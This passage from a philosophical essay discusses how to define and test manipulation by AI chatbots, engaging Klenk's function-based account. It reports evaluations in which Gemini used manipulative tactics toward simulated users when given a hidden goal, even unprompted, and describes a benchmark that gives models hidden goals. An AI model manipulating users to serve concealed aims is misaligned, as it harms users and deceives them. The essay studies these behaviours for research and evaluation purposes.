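Klenk's other example of a manipulative design is a "roach motel", a service that is easy to join but exhausting to cancel. Its customers may fully understand this. If they think cancelling is worth an hour's trouble but keep putting it off, they are acting akratically, and the mistake account still applies even if nobody intended them to. If an hour's trouble really is worse for them than another year's subscription, they are trapped but aren't making a mistake, and the account has the same difficulty as it does with the camping trip.

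Klenk also doubts that anyone can recognize manipulation from wording alone. "You promised to give it to me!" may be part of a guilt trip or a fair complaint, and he concludes that we probably need to know why the speaker said it. That is a serious problem for rules like CogManip's. Under an objective standard, however, we can also tell the two apart by checking whether the listener did promise and how guilty he should feel about breaking his word.

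Dropping the intention requirement, however, makes it harder to distinguish manipulation from honest error. Hanna's condition that manipulators use nonrational means excludes a chatbot that gets a date wrong, but not one that misreads a medical leaflet and warns a patient, in alarming language, about a side effect the drug doesn't have. A person who did the same would seem careless or unlucky rather than manipulative.

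A test of results also misses failed attempts. If a chatbot tries to make a user feel guilty for logging off and he laughs, the attempt hasn't left him with any fault. A company deciding whether to release the chatbot would still want to know about the attempt, because it might work on a lonelier user. Akbulut and colleagues make a similar case for measuring tactics. Before a system is released, its behavior is what testers can reliably observe, and some attempts may be wrong whether or not they work.

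A system's purpose also helps predict what it will do next. Suppose two chatbots each give a customer the same accurate warning about a rival's product, one because the product is dangerous and the other because it is trying to sell its own company's version. An objective test of this one conversation wouldn't distinguish the two, because the customer's belief is equally good in both cases. But only the second chatbot is likely to invent a danger when there isn't one.

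Klenk thinks his view can include purposes without assuming that AI systems have intentions. A means of influence can have a function. For example, a recommendation to watch another video can serve to keep people on a website. On his view, influence is manipulative if its function isn't to reveal reasons. He suggests comparing what a system says with what it would have said if its aim had been to reveal reasons. He admits a risk that generative AI will then always count as manipulative, because such systems may be indifferent to truth in general.

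The DeepMind researchers have already made a similar comparison. Besides running experiments with people, they had Gemini discuss policies with simulated users under three sets of instructions. When its task was to help the user reach a decision, 1.9 percent of its responses contained at least one of the eight tactics. The figure was 22.3 percent when Gemini had a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate, and 64.5 percent when it was also told to manipulate. The 22.3 percent figure is the most informative, because it suggests that Gemini used the tactics to serve the goal without being asked to. The researchers could find this out without settling whether Gemini has intentions.

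CogManip takes a more direct approach by having each model write down its thoughts before it speaks and letting the judge read them. But the researchers instruct the model to explain how it will achieve its hidden goal, so the strategy the judge finds is partly one they asked for. Changing a system's goal and watching what else changes is probably a better way to learn its purposes, though it doesn't show whether users end up believing anything false.
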